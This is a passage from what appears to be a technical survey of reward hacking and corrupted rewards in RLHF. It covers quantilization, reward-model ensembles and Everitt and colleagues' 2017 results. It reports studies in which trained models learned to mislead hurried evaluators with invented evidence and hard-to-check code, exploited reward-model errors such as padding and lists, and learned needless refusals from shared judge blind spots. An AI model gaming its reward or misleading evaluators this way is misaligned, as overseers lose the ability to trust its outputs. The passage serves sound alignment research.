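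This result is among the closest in form to the mirror-image proof of 2017 in the work on learned rewards, since two possible true rewards produce identical evidence. In Theorem 11 every true reward remains possible, but here the reward is uncertain only up to changes that cancel out under the labelers' beliefs. Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity and prove that feedback determines everything else about the reward, apart from a constant. The example with the long log has no ambiguity, and correcting for the labelers' beliefs recovers the true reward. Small mistakes about those beliefs then cause only small errors in the recovered reward.

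Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. In one of those three, some ambiguity remained, and they attributed the success to luck. The simulated labelers' beliefs were known, whereas real labelers' beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about the complete state of a computer.

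### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at looking right than at being right. On a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had only three minutes to judge an answer. On a programming task, 10 students had only ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Because both tasks have known right answers, the experiment could measure the gap between what labels imply and what people want, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero by using a gold model.

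The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to that kind of task and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose easy tests because evaluators tend to write simple ones. Evaluators then judged answers that the models gave before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written each answer.

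| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They were no less careful, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. When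 Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF caused these results. They examined the code and found that on the reading task, the reward models received only the question, the two choices and the policy's argument, without the passage. The policy did receive the passage, but training cut it so short that in 86–88% of cases it no longer contained the information needed to answer. Wen told them that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but those judges had other aids. Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention that the reward models lacked the passage.

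Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer language model and with the full passage given to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passage again as before, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the score rose, so the newer model or their other changes must explain part of the difference.

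They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the evaluators' error rates are still valid measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But the critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces such models. A reward model without access to the passage can reward an argument for sounding right but cannot check whether it is right. The reading task is therefore an extreme case of what Lang and colleagues describe, in which the scorer observes almost nothing. The objection applies less to the programming result, although training also truncated about a third of the problems in that setting.

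### Two worlds with the same labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, considers labels that are systematically biased on a share α of prompts, called the hard prompts. There are two possible worlds, plus and minus, whose true rewards differ only on the hard prompts, where each world's best answer is the wrong choice in the other. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. On hard prompts, labels favor the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. Let γ be the average true reward lost by following the wrong world's best policy. Gaikwad's first theorem states that after n labels, any learner's worst-case loss is at least

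(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε).

This lower bound shrinks toward zero as labels accumulate, but in the set-up as described, even unlimited data would not solve the problem. Let ε be 0.1, and take a hard prompt where answer A is better in the plus world and answer B is better in the minus world. Labels favor the better answer 60% of the time in the plus world and 40% of the time in the minus world, so they favor A 60% of the time in both. Because reversing both the reward and the bias leaves the label probabilities unchanged, it is impossible to distinguish the two worlds from any amount of data. If the wrong choice causes the same loss in both worlds, averaging over them as in the 2017 proof gives a worst-case loss of at least γ/2 for any n.

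Under this literal reading, Gaikwad's bound is true but much too weak, and the paper's second theorem is false. That theorem claims that if an oracle identifies the hard prompts, a learner can tell which world it is in by taking a majority vote of the labels on those prompts. The vote can't distinguish the two worlds, because the majority favors A in both.

The proofs use different labels, which favor A 60% of the time in the plus world and 40% in the minus world, and the formulas are correct for these labels. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from γ/4 to about 0.004γ after 1,000 labels. But these labels favor the truly better answer 60% of the time in both worlds, so they are noisy but not misleading. The proofs therefore hold for random noise, which more data can overcome. Systematic bias of the kind Gaikwad describes leads to a stronger but already known conclusion, the mirror-image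 result from 2017 limited to a share α of prompts.

### How much a proxy must get right

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter standard, calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. When every policy is available, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy reaches each outcome. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and a proxy ranks them correctly but gives them 1, 0.7 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a proxy reward of 0.7. A policy that gives the best answer three times in four and the worst answer otherwise has an expected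 reward of 0.75 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If only a finite set of policies is available, nontrivial unhackable proxies always exist.

The proxy in this example is harmless if the agent optimizes it fully, because it still ranks the best answer first. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward below the base policy's. By this definition, a policy past its peak in Gao and colleagues' curves is not yet hacking its reward as long as its true reward is still above the base policy's.

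Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and can choose among a vast number of outcomes. Its fixed proxy reward judges only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward, which can't exceed the length of the message the designer sends. If developers choose which answers to compare without regard to the true reward, each label adds at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues give conditions under which avoiding catastrophe would take impractically many bits. Their key assumption is that skillfully pursuing an arbitrary goal is far worse than acting blindly. For example, an untrained coding agent in charge of a power grid's software would probably achieve nothing, while a superintelligent one with a slightly wrong goal could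 remake the grid in ways nobody wanted. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount makes outcomes valuable as well as safe. This resembles the peak in the measured curves, though those curves come from models that wrote single answers and didn't have such a wide range of outcomes to choose from.

### What would avoid each failure

| Result | Extra structure that would avoid the failure |
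|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues | Enough data on bad answers for the reward model's level of error |
| Lang and colleagues | Labelers who see everything relevant, or known beliefs that leave no ambiguity |
| Gaikwad, read literally | Some labels on hard prompts that the learner knows to be sound |
| Skalse and colleagues | A finite set of policies, with a proxy suited to it |
| Marklund and colleagues | A limit on the agent's capability, or an objective that judges actions directly |

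Data coverage, in the first row, is the condition developers can do most to improve. They can collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, although there may be too many kinds of bad answer to cover them all. More coverage does not help when labelers cannot see the error, as in Lang and colleagues' examples. Even a reward model trained on sound labels has no labels for most answers, whereas the agent in the 2017 paper can observe a reward in every state but cannot trust it.

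## Voting among several reward models

An agent that cannot trust one reward reading can check it against another. Everitt and colleagues based their main positive result on this idea, and researchers have tried something similar with language models by scoring each answer with several reward models. Both approaches fail when the sources make the same mistakes.

### Learning about one state from another

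In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, the robot can't check the reading from another room. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. Each state s has its own observed reward function R̂_s. When the agent is in s, it receives a randomly chosen state s′ and a report R̂_s(s′) of the reward there, which is blank if s gives no information about s′. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen how valuable showering is. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every report about another state is blank.

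Decoupling alone is not enough. If every state's reports may be wrong, an agent cannot tell a world without corruption from one where all the reports are corrupt but agree with each other, so a version of the no-free-lunch theorem still holds. Everitt and colleagues again assume limited corruption, this time based on the state where the agent receives a report. Reports received in safe states are always correct or blank, as are those received in all but q of the risky states. In those q states, reports can take any value.

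Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂, whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. In both states the agent receives the same two reports, that s₁ is worth 0 and s₂ is worth 1. It knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent would see only the 0 while in s₁ and only the 1 while in s₂.

| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | States that must be corrupt, decoupled feedback | States that must be corrupt, ordinary feedback |
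|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | Both | s₂ |
| 1 and 1 | Both | s₁ |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

The agent can rule out any row that needs two corrupt states. With decoupled feedback, only the first row remains, so the agent knows the true rewards, whereas ordinary feedback leaves three rows.

### A majority of observers

Theorem 19 extends this reasoning to any number of states. An agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. It relies on the safe state's report in the first case and takes a majority vote in the second. At most q of the reports are wrong, so more than q are right, and the right ones all agree because a state has only one true reward. If q is 2, reports on the shower from five states are enough. Two corrupt states might both report a reward of 1,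 but the other three would outvote them.

The agent in the proof moves at random until it has received every available report in every state. Everitt and colleagues show that this takes at most 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps on average, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is an upper bound on the expected travel time between any two states. For ten states, three actions and D = 4, the bound is about 105 million steps. That many steps would be impractical, but the proof only requires the number to be finite.

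Theorem 16 showed that the CR agent, which treats reward as evidence, could fail almost completely. Theorem 20 shows that its regret per step falls to zero under the conditions of Theorem 19. Under those conditions, an agent that first explored to learn the rewards and then acted on them would also have regret per step that falls to zero in every environment of the class. The CR agent has the highest expected true reward of any agent, and it assigns every environment a nonzero probability. If it kept losing reward in even one environment, the exploring agent would eventually have a higher expected true reward, which is a contradiction.

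### Independent and shared mistakes

Theorem 19 assumes a limit on how many observers can be wrong, and it doesn't involve probability or independence. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for reward models, so the practical question is how often most of them are wrong about the same answer.

Suppose three scorers each misjudge 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong about a given answer with probability

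3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

so the majority misjudges only 2.8% of answers. If all three misjudge the same answers, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third scorers add nothing.

Real scorers fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three misjudge the same 5% of answers, and each independently misjudges about another 5%. The majority vote is then wrong on about 5.8% of answers. Adding a hundred more scorers of the same kind would lower that to 5% but no further.

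These rates describe ordinary answers, but optimization changes which answers the policy writes. The vote adds little to the reward of an answer that only one scorer overrates, but if all of them overrate an answer, it gains as much as it would from a single scorer. Training against the vote therefore steers the policy toward the shared 5%, the answers that all the scorers overrate.

### Five reward models in place of one

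In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with ensembles. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

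| Answer about the wine stain | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Padded | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The mean ranks the padded answer first because one member scores it far too high. The other two methods don't rank it first. Taking the lowest score prevents overrating as long as one member scores the answer soundly, whereas a majority vote needs most members to do so. But one member can also lower a good answer's final score by underrating it.

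The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random to imitate the disagreement among human labelers. With best-of-n, they used up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats of KL divergence. The gold score never declined when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty, but it declined when they used the mean and the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

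Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and performance fell considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximized the mean, but only by about 20% when it maximized the variance-penalized score. This is good evidence that the policy had been exploiting the errors of individual models and that the penalty reduced the reward for doing so.

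But the experiment favors ensembles, because labels reversed at random contain no pattern that all five models could learn. Human mistakes often follow a pattern, such as a preference for length, and every model trained on the labels can learn it.

### Members with different pretraining

An earlier experiment had given reason to doubt that such ensembles were diverse enough. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to use disagreement among reward models as a sign of likely error. They started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new final layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. To measure the errors exactly, they took the labels from another model whose predictions they knew. The rank correlation between disagreement and error never exceeded 0.36, and using disagreement to choose which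 comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they shared their pretraining.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, producing 25 reward models of each size.

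The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences became clearer when they were used to select summaries. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 points on average. The rise was 1.96 points when measured by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from preferences that models with different pretraining did not share.

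Eisenstein and colleagues had to correct for each reward model's arbitrary zero point before combining scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt ten points below the others, its score will always be the lowest. They added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each compared pair toward a sum of zero, which gives the models roughly the same zero point.

They compared an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining against an ensemble of five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. In best-of-64 sampling on summarization, the selected summary beat the base policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the pretraining ensemble. The method of combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. For the pretraining ensemble, taking the lowest score gave 88.3%,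 slightly worse than taking the mean.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther from the base and produced clear overoptimization. The scores below come from a larger T5 reward model and are for a dialogue assistant trained against the smallest reward models. Each ensemble's reward was the mean of its members' rewards.

| Weight of KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
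|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakened, the score fell in all three columns, but later and less for the pretraining ensemble. These figures may overstate how well the ensembles perform, because the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, they found more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

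### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that their dialogue assistant gave about 50% of its answers as lists after they trained it against the ensemble, up from a lower share before training. The same happened when they trained it against three of the ensemble's five members individually. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. A third policy, which they rewarded for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors.

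The labels explain some of these habits better than others. Preferred summaries in the training data were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training greatly exaggerated this difference. But lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue answers, so the labelers had shown no clear preference for them. Several reward models with different pretraining seeds still favored lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, their agreement is least informative about the answers a heavily optimized policy writes, which are far from that data.

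*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three scoring layers on one shared network did about as well under PPO as three separate reward models, while using less computation. This may also mean that fine-tuning several copies of one model adds little more variety than putting several scoring layers on one network.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to measure the cost of shared errors. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

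σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J.

The group is therefore equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true equivalent number could be higher, because they measured the errors against another learned judge. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in such a reference judge is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges being tested.

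They also prove that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge gives the padded wine-stain answer 2 points. It may deserve 2, or it may deserve 1, with every judge overrating it by 1. The scores and the disagreement between judges are the same in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them. Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image argument has the same form.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking and derives a rate of convergence. The argument relies on the proxy's average distance from the true reward on the base policy's answers. When that distance is small, gains on the proxy carry over to the true reward. Averaging can shrink the distance only to the extent that the individual models' errors cancel.

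### Judges from different model families

More varied judges should share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with four language models from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). Each judged solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by the probability it gave to the word "Yes", and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward kept rising. This shows that using different model families is not enough by itself to prevent overoptimization. A more careful design might still do better, because this test used the mean, the least cautious way of combining scores, and one of the four judges was the model being trained.

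Afrin and Shihab tested five judges from three model families on 120 problems, with 32 solutions to each written by a small language model. For 36.7% of the problems, at least one solution was correct. The judge that had done best on separate data picked a correct solution for 7.5% of the problems, and averaging all five judges' scores raised this to 10.0%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. Averaged over every possible panel, going from one judge to five added 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The gain is probably real, but it is small compared with the 26.7-point gap that remained between the ensemble and perfect selection.

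Shared errors can also make a policy refuse too often. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges that underrate correct answers of a particular kind. A model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse questions of that kind even when it can answer them correctly, and a jury of judges doesn't correct the error if its members share it. The paper also cites 2025 work by Goel and others, who found that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. If that trend continues, choosing judges from different developers will provide less independence.

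### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Subtracting the variance of an ensemble is one form of pessimism, the policy of marking down a score when there is reason to doubt it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get their doubt from a different source and need only one reward model. They sampled ordinary answers from the base policy and trained a small network to predict the values that each answer produces in one layer of the reward model. The network predicts these values well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones. Its squared error α therefore serves as a measure of strangeness, and best-of-n picks the answer with the highest

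r(y) − λα(y),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method reverses a known technique for encouraging exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a network predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems. They tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

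| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the best method was to ignore the reward and pick the most typical answer. The penalty evidently works, but the reward model did more harm than good on those two benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about whether pessimism can protect a useful reward.

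Using layer values as the target also mattered. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples did not exceed 74.9% at any penalty strength. They prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with the number of samples, but only for linear rewards and under strong assumptions.

In the 2017 paper's terms, this method treats the base policy's typical answers somewhat like safe states, where the score is reliable. It therefore cannot correct errors on typical answers. If the base policy often pads its answers and the reward model favors padding, a padded answer receives little penalty. A correct answer may also lose points for an unusual style.

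### Ensembles and the 2017 remedy

Taken literally, Theorem 19 can't apply to an ensemble of reward models. The theorem counts an observer as corrupt if any of its reports is wrong, and every reward model misjudges some answers, so sound observers could never outnumber corrupt ones. The voting argument requires only that most members are right about each answer, even if different members are wrong about different answers. The ensembles' gains suggest that they come closer to this condition for errors that depend on the random seed, but they do not meet it for errors such as overrating answers with lists.

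The more serious difference from Everitt and colleagues' proposal is that an ensemble's members may all learn from the same labels. Differences among the members can then reduce errors in predicting the labels, but they cannot correct errors in the labels themselves. If hurried evaluators accept a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, five reward models will learn to accept such answers as readily as one. To make the majority vote reliable, Everitt and colleagues recommended combining different kinds of sources, such as human behavior, stories and careful evaluations, which are less likely to fail together.

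In Aouad and colleagues' model, the number of comparisons limits what a developer can achieve, however the developer uses them. An ensemble could therefore bring a policy closer to that limit but could not raise it. Their model leaves out what language models learn in pretraining, which may be why ensembles built from different pretraining runs helped.

Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues cite the 2017 paper. Coste and colleagues credit earlier machine-learning research that combined several networks to make predictions more robust. Eisenstein and colleagues start from the observation that models with equal test accuracy can behave differently on new data. Both papers do cite a 2020 DeepMind article on agents that exploit flawed objectives, written in part by Krakovna, Everitt and Legg, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper. Still, both groups seem to have arrived at ensembles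 independently of that paper.

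## Quantilization and limits on optimization

A majority vote needs several sources of reward, and many agents have only one. For those agents, Everitt and colleagues proposed quantilization, which limits how hard the agent optimizes the reward without correcting the reward itself. They took the idea from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Taylor presented it at a 2016 workshop.

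### Choosing at random from the top

Instead of taking the action with the highest score, as a maximizer does, a quantilizer takes a random action from the top fraction f of a base distribution, ranked by score. The base distribution sets how probable each action is before any optimization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

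For the question about the wine stain, the base distribution could be the base policy. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the answers the base policy might give by score and keeps the top ones that together make up 10% of the policy's output. It then draws one of these at random. Each is ten times as probable as it was under the base policy, and all other answers have probability zero.

Taylor's guarantee follows from this cap. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) any measure of harm that is never negative. Then

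Q(a) ≤ p(a)/f for every action, so

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/f) × Σ p(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction f of the base distribution, ranked by reward, causes at most 1/f times the base distribution's expected harm. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If the base policy recommends bleach once in 10,000 answers, a 0.1-quantilizer recommends it at most once in 1,000, however highly the reward model scores it.

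No other rule that gives this guarantee for every possible kind of harm gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a single action causes all the harm, the guarantee holds only if that action's probability is at most 1/f times its base probability. Any action could be the harmful one, so this cap must apply to every action. An agent maximizes its expected score under the cap by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions to their limits and leaving out the rest, as a quantilizer does.

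The guarantee also addresses an old objection to agents that aim for a good-enough result. Such an agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to reach almost any target. A quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare under its base distribution.

MIRI mentions two situations where quantilizers behave poorly. In the first, ordinary actions already have very good or very bad consequences. For example, if a typical trader's deals are each equally likely to win or lose $100, the expected loss is $50 per deal, counting wins as zero. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected loss is then guaranteed to be at most $500 per deal, which gives no protection because no deal can lose more than $100. The guarantee is useful only against harms that are rare in the base distribution.

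The second situation is a series of choices. If an agent 0.1-quantilizes each of three steps separately, some sequences of three actions become 1,000 times as probable as before. The limit of ten still holds for harm that each step causes on its own, but not for harm that depends on the combination, such as three computer commands that are harmless individually but together delete a company's files.

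### The 2017 regret bound

Everitt and colleagues adapted quantilization to corrupted rewards. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The threshold δ is fixed, whereas Taylor fixed the fraction.

Theorem 23 applies to the easy environments described earlier, where good states are common and the agent can stay wherever it likes. Let x be the largest share of states that can be corrupt. With a threshold of δ = 1 − √x, the agent's regret per step approaches at most

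1 − (1 − √x)².

To see why, start with any threshold δ. In an easy environment, at least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more. Corruption can add some bad states to the draw, but the chance of choosing one of them is at most x/(1 − δ). The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).

A lower threshold includes more sound states, so the agent is less likely to choose a corrupt one, but the added states are worth less. The expression is greatest when (1 − δ)² = x, where it equals (1 − √x)². Since the best possible reward is 1 per step, this gives the theorem.

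If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the quantilizer's regret is at most about 0.06. In the earlier example with 1,000 states, two of them corrupt, an agent that settles on its favorite state can have a regret of 0.999, while the quantilizer's is at most 0.09. The bound rises quickly as corruption spreads, to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and 0.75 when a quarter are.

Random choice helps only because corruption, as noted earlier, tends to occur in the states that agents prefer rather than in random ones.

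It also matters whether an agent randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose an agent has 100 buttons. One leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An agent that presses buttons at random will end up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. The quantilizing agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it picks the sound one half the time. A language model that samples whole answers is closer to the agent pressing buttons. If it has thousands of ways to write a padded answer and the reward model overrates them all, a random draw from its highest-scoring answers will usually be padded.

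For tasks where an agent can't simply stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues also defined a general quantilizing agent. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies would not work, since many of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent first estimates the value of every fixed policy. It then looks for groups of states, with no state in more than one group, such that some policy collects an average observed reward of at least δ from each group, spread over all the states in it. Finally, it picks one of these states at random and follows the policy for that state's group. Theorem 28 limits its regret per step to

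1 − δ × (1 − q/m),

where q is the number of corrupt states and m is the number of states in all the groups together.

Everitt and colleagues called this agent unsuitable for practical use because it needs too much data, memory and computation. A grid of 25 tiles with five possible moves has 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that always make the same move on the same tile. The bound can also be weak. An agent that spends most of its time traveling between rewards collects little from any one state, so groups may exist only when δ is close to zero.

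### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a small grid that fits the 25-tile example. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning took a random action 10% of the time, and a "softmax" version chose actions at random but favored those with higher estimated value. The table gives the average true reward per step.

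| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.92. With four goal tiles, the quantilizers had about the same observed reward but a far higher true reward. Their true reward varied widely between runs, because runs that settled on the corrupt tile got almost none.

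With one goal tile, the theorem's recommended threshold (0.8) did little better than Q-learning, partly because the grid does not meet the theorem's conditions. An easy environment can have at most 20 of the 25 tiles worth less than 0.8, but this one had 24. That doesn't fully explain the result, because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so admit the same two tiles under the simple definition. Each quantilizer should therefore have chosen the goal in about half its runs and averaged 0.45. A score of 0.05 over 100 runs is too low to be chance. The tested agent must have differed from the simple definition in a way that affected results when good tiles were scarce, perhaps in how it estimated each tile's value.

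### Best-of-n as a near-quantilizer

Best-of-n has the same limit on expected harm as a 1/n-quantilizer. It can return an answer only if that answer is among its n draws, and the probability of this is at most n times the answer's base probability. The limit also follows from the total harm of the draws, because the returned answer can't be more harmful than all n draws combined, and their expected total harm is n times the base policy's.

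Under the same limit, a true quantilizer achieves a higher average score than best-of-n. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 1/100-quantilizer's answers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and best-of-100 answers average 2.51. Best-of-n averages less because it gives some probability to lower-scoring answers. It still multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring answer by almost n, so if that answer is corrupt, best-of-n offers hardly any more protection than it guarantees.

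Suppose the base policy gives a certain corrupt answer once in 10,000 draws, and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-n returns it whenever it appears at least once, which has probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

Suppose also that all other scores are correct and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the corrupt answer has a true value of 0, the same as an average answer.

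| n | Chance of returning the corrupt answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.42 |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 0.01 |

A single rare error is enough to make true reward rise and then fall. The guarantee is nearly exact up to n = 1,000, where it limits the chance of selecting the error to 10%. At n = 10,000 the limit reaches 100%, so it gives no protection. Gao and colleagues' largest experiments, with 60,000 samples, were far beyond that point for an error this rare.

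A developer can get close to true quantilization with a small change, returning one of the top k draws at random. The limit then falls from n to n/k. With 1,000 draws and k = 10, the corrupt answer's chance falls from 9.5% to 1%. However, average quality when no corrupt answer interferes also falls, from 3.24 to about 2.7. The change is worthwhile if the corrupt answer does serious harm, but not in the example above, where that answer is merely average.

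The guarantee does not protect against errors that are common in the base policy. In tests by Yu and colleagues on BIG-Bench Hard, best-of-512 was almost always wrong. The base policy gave wrong answers so often that a limit of 512 times their base rate allowed any error rate up to 100%. The same applies to padding and unnecessary lists, which ordinary policies often produce.

### What a KL limit allows

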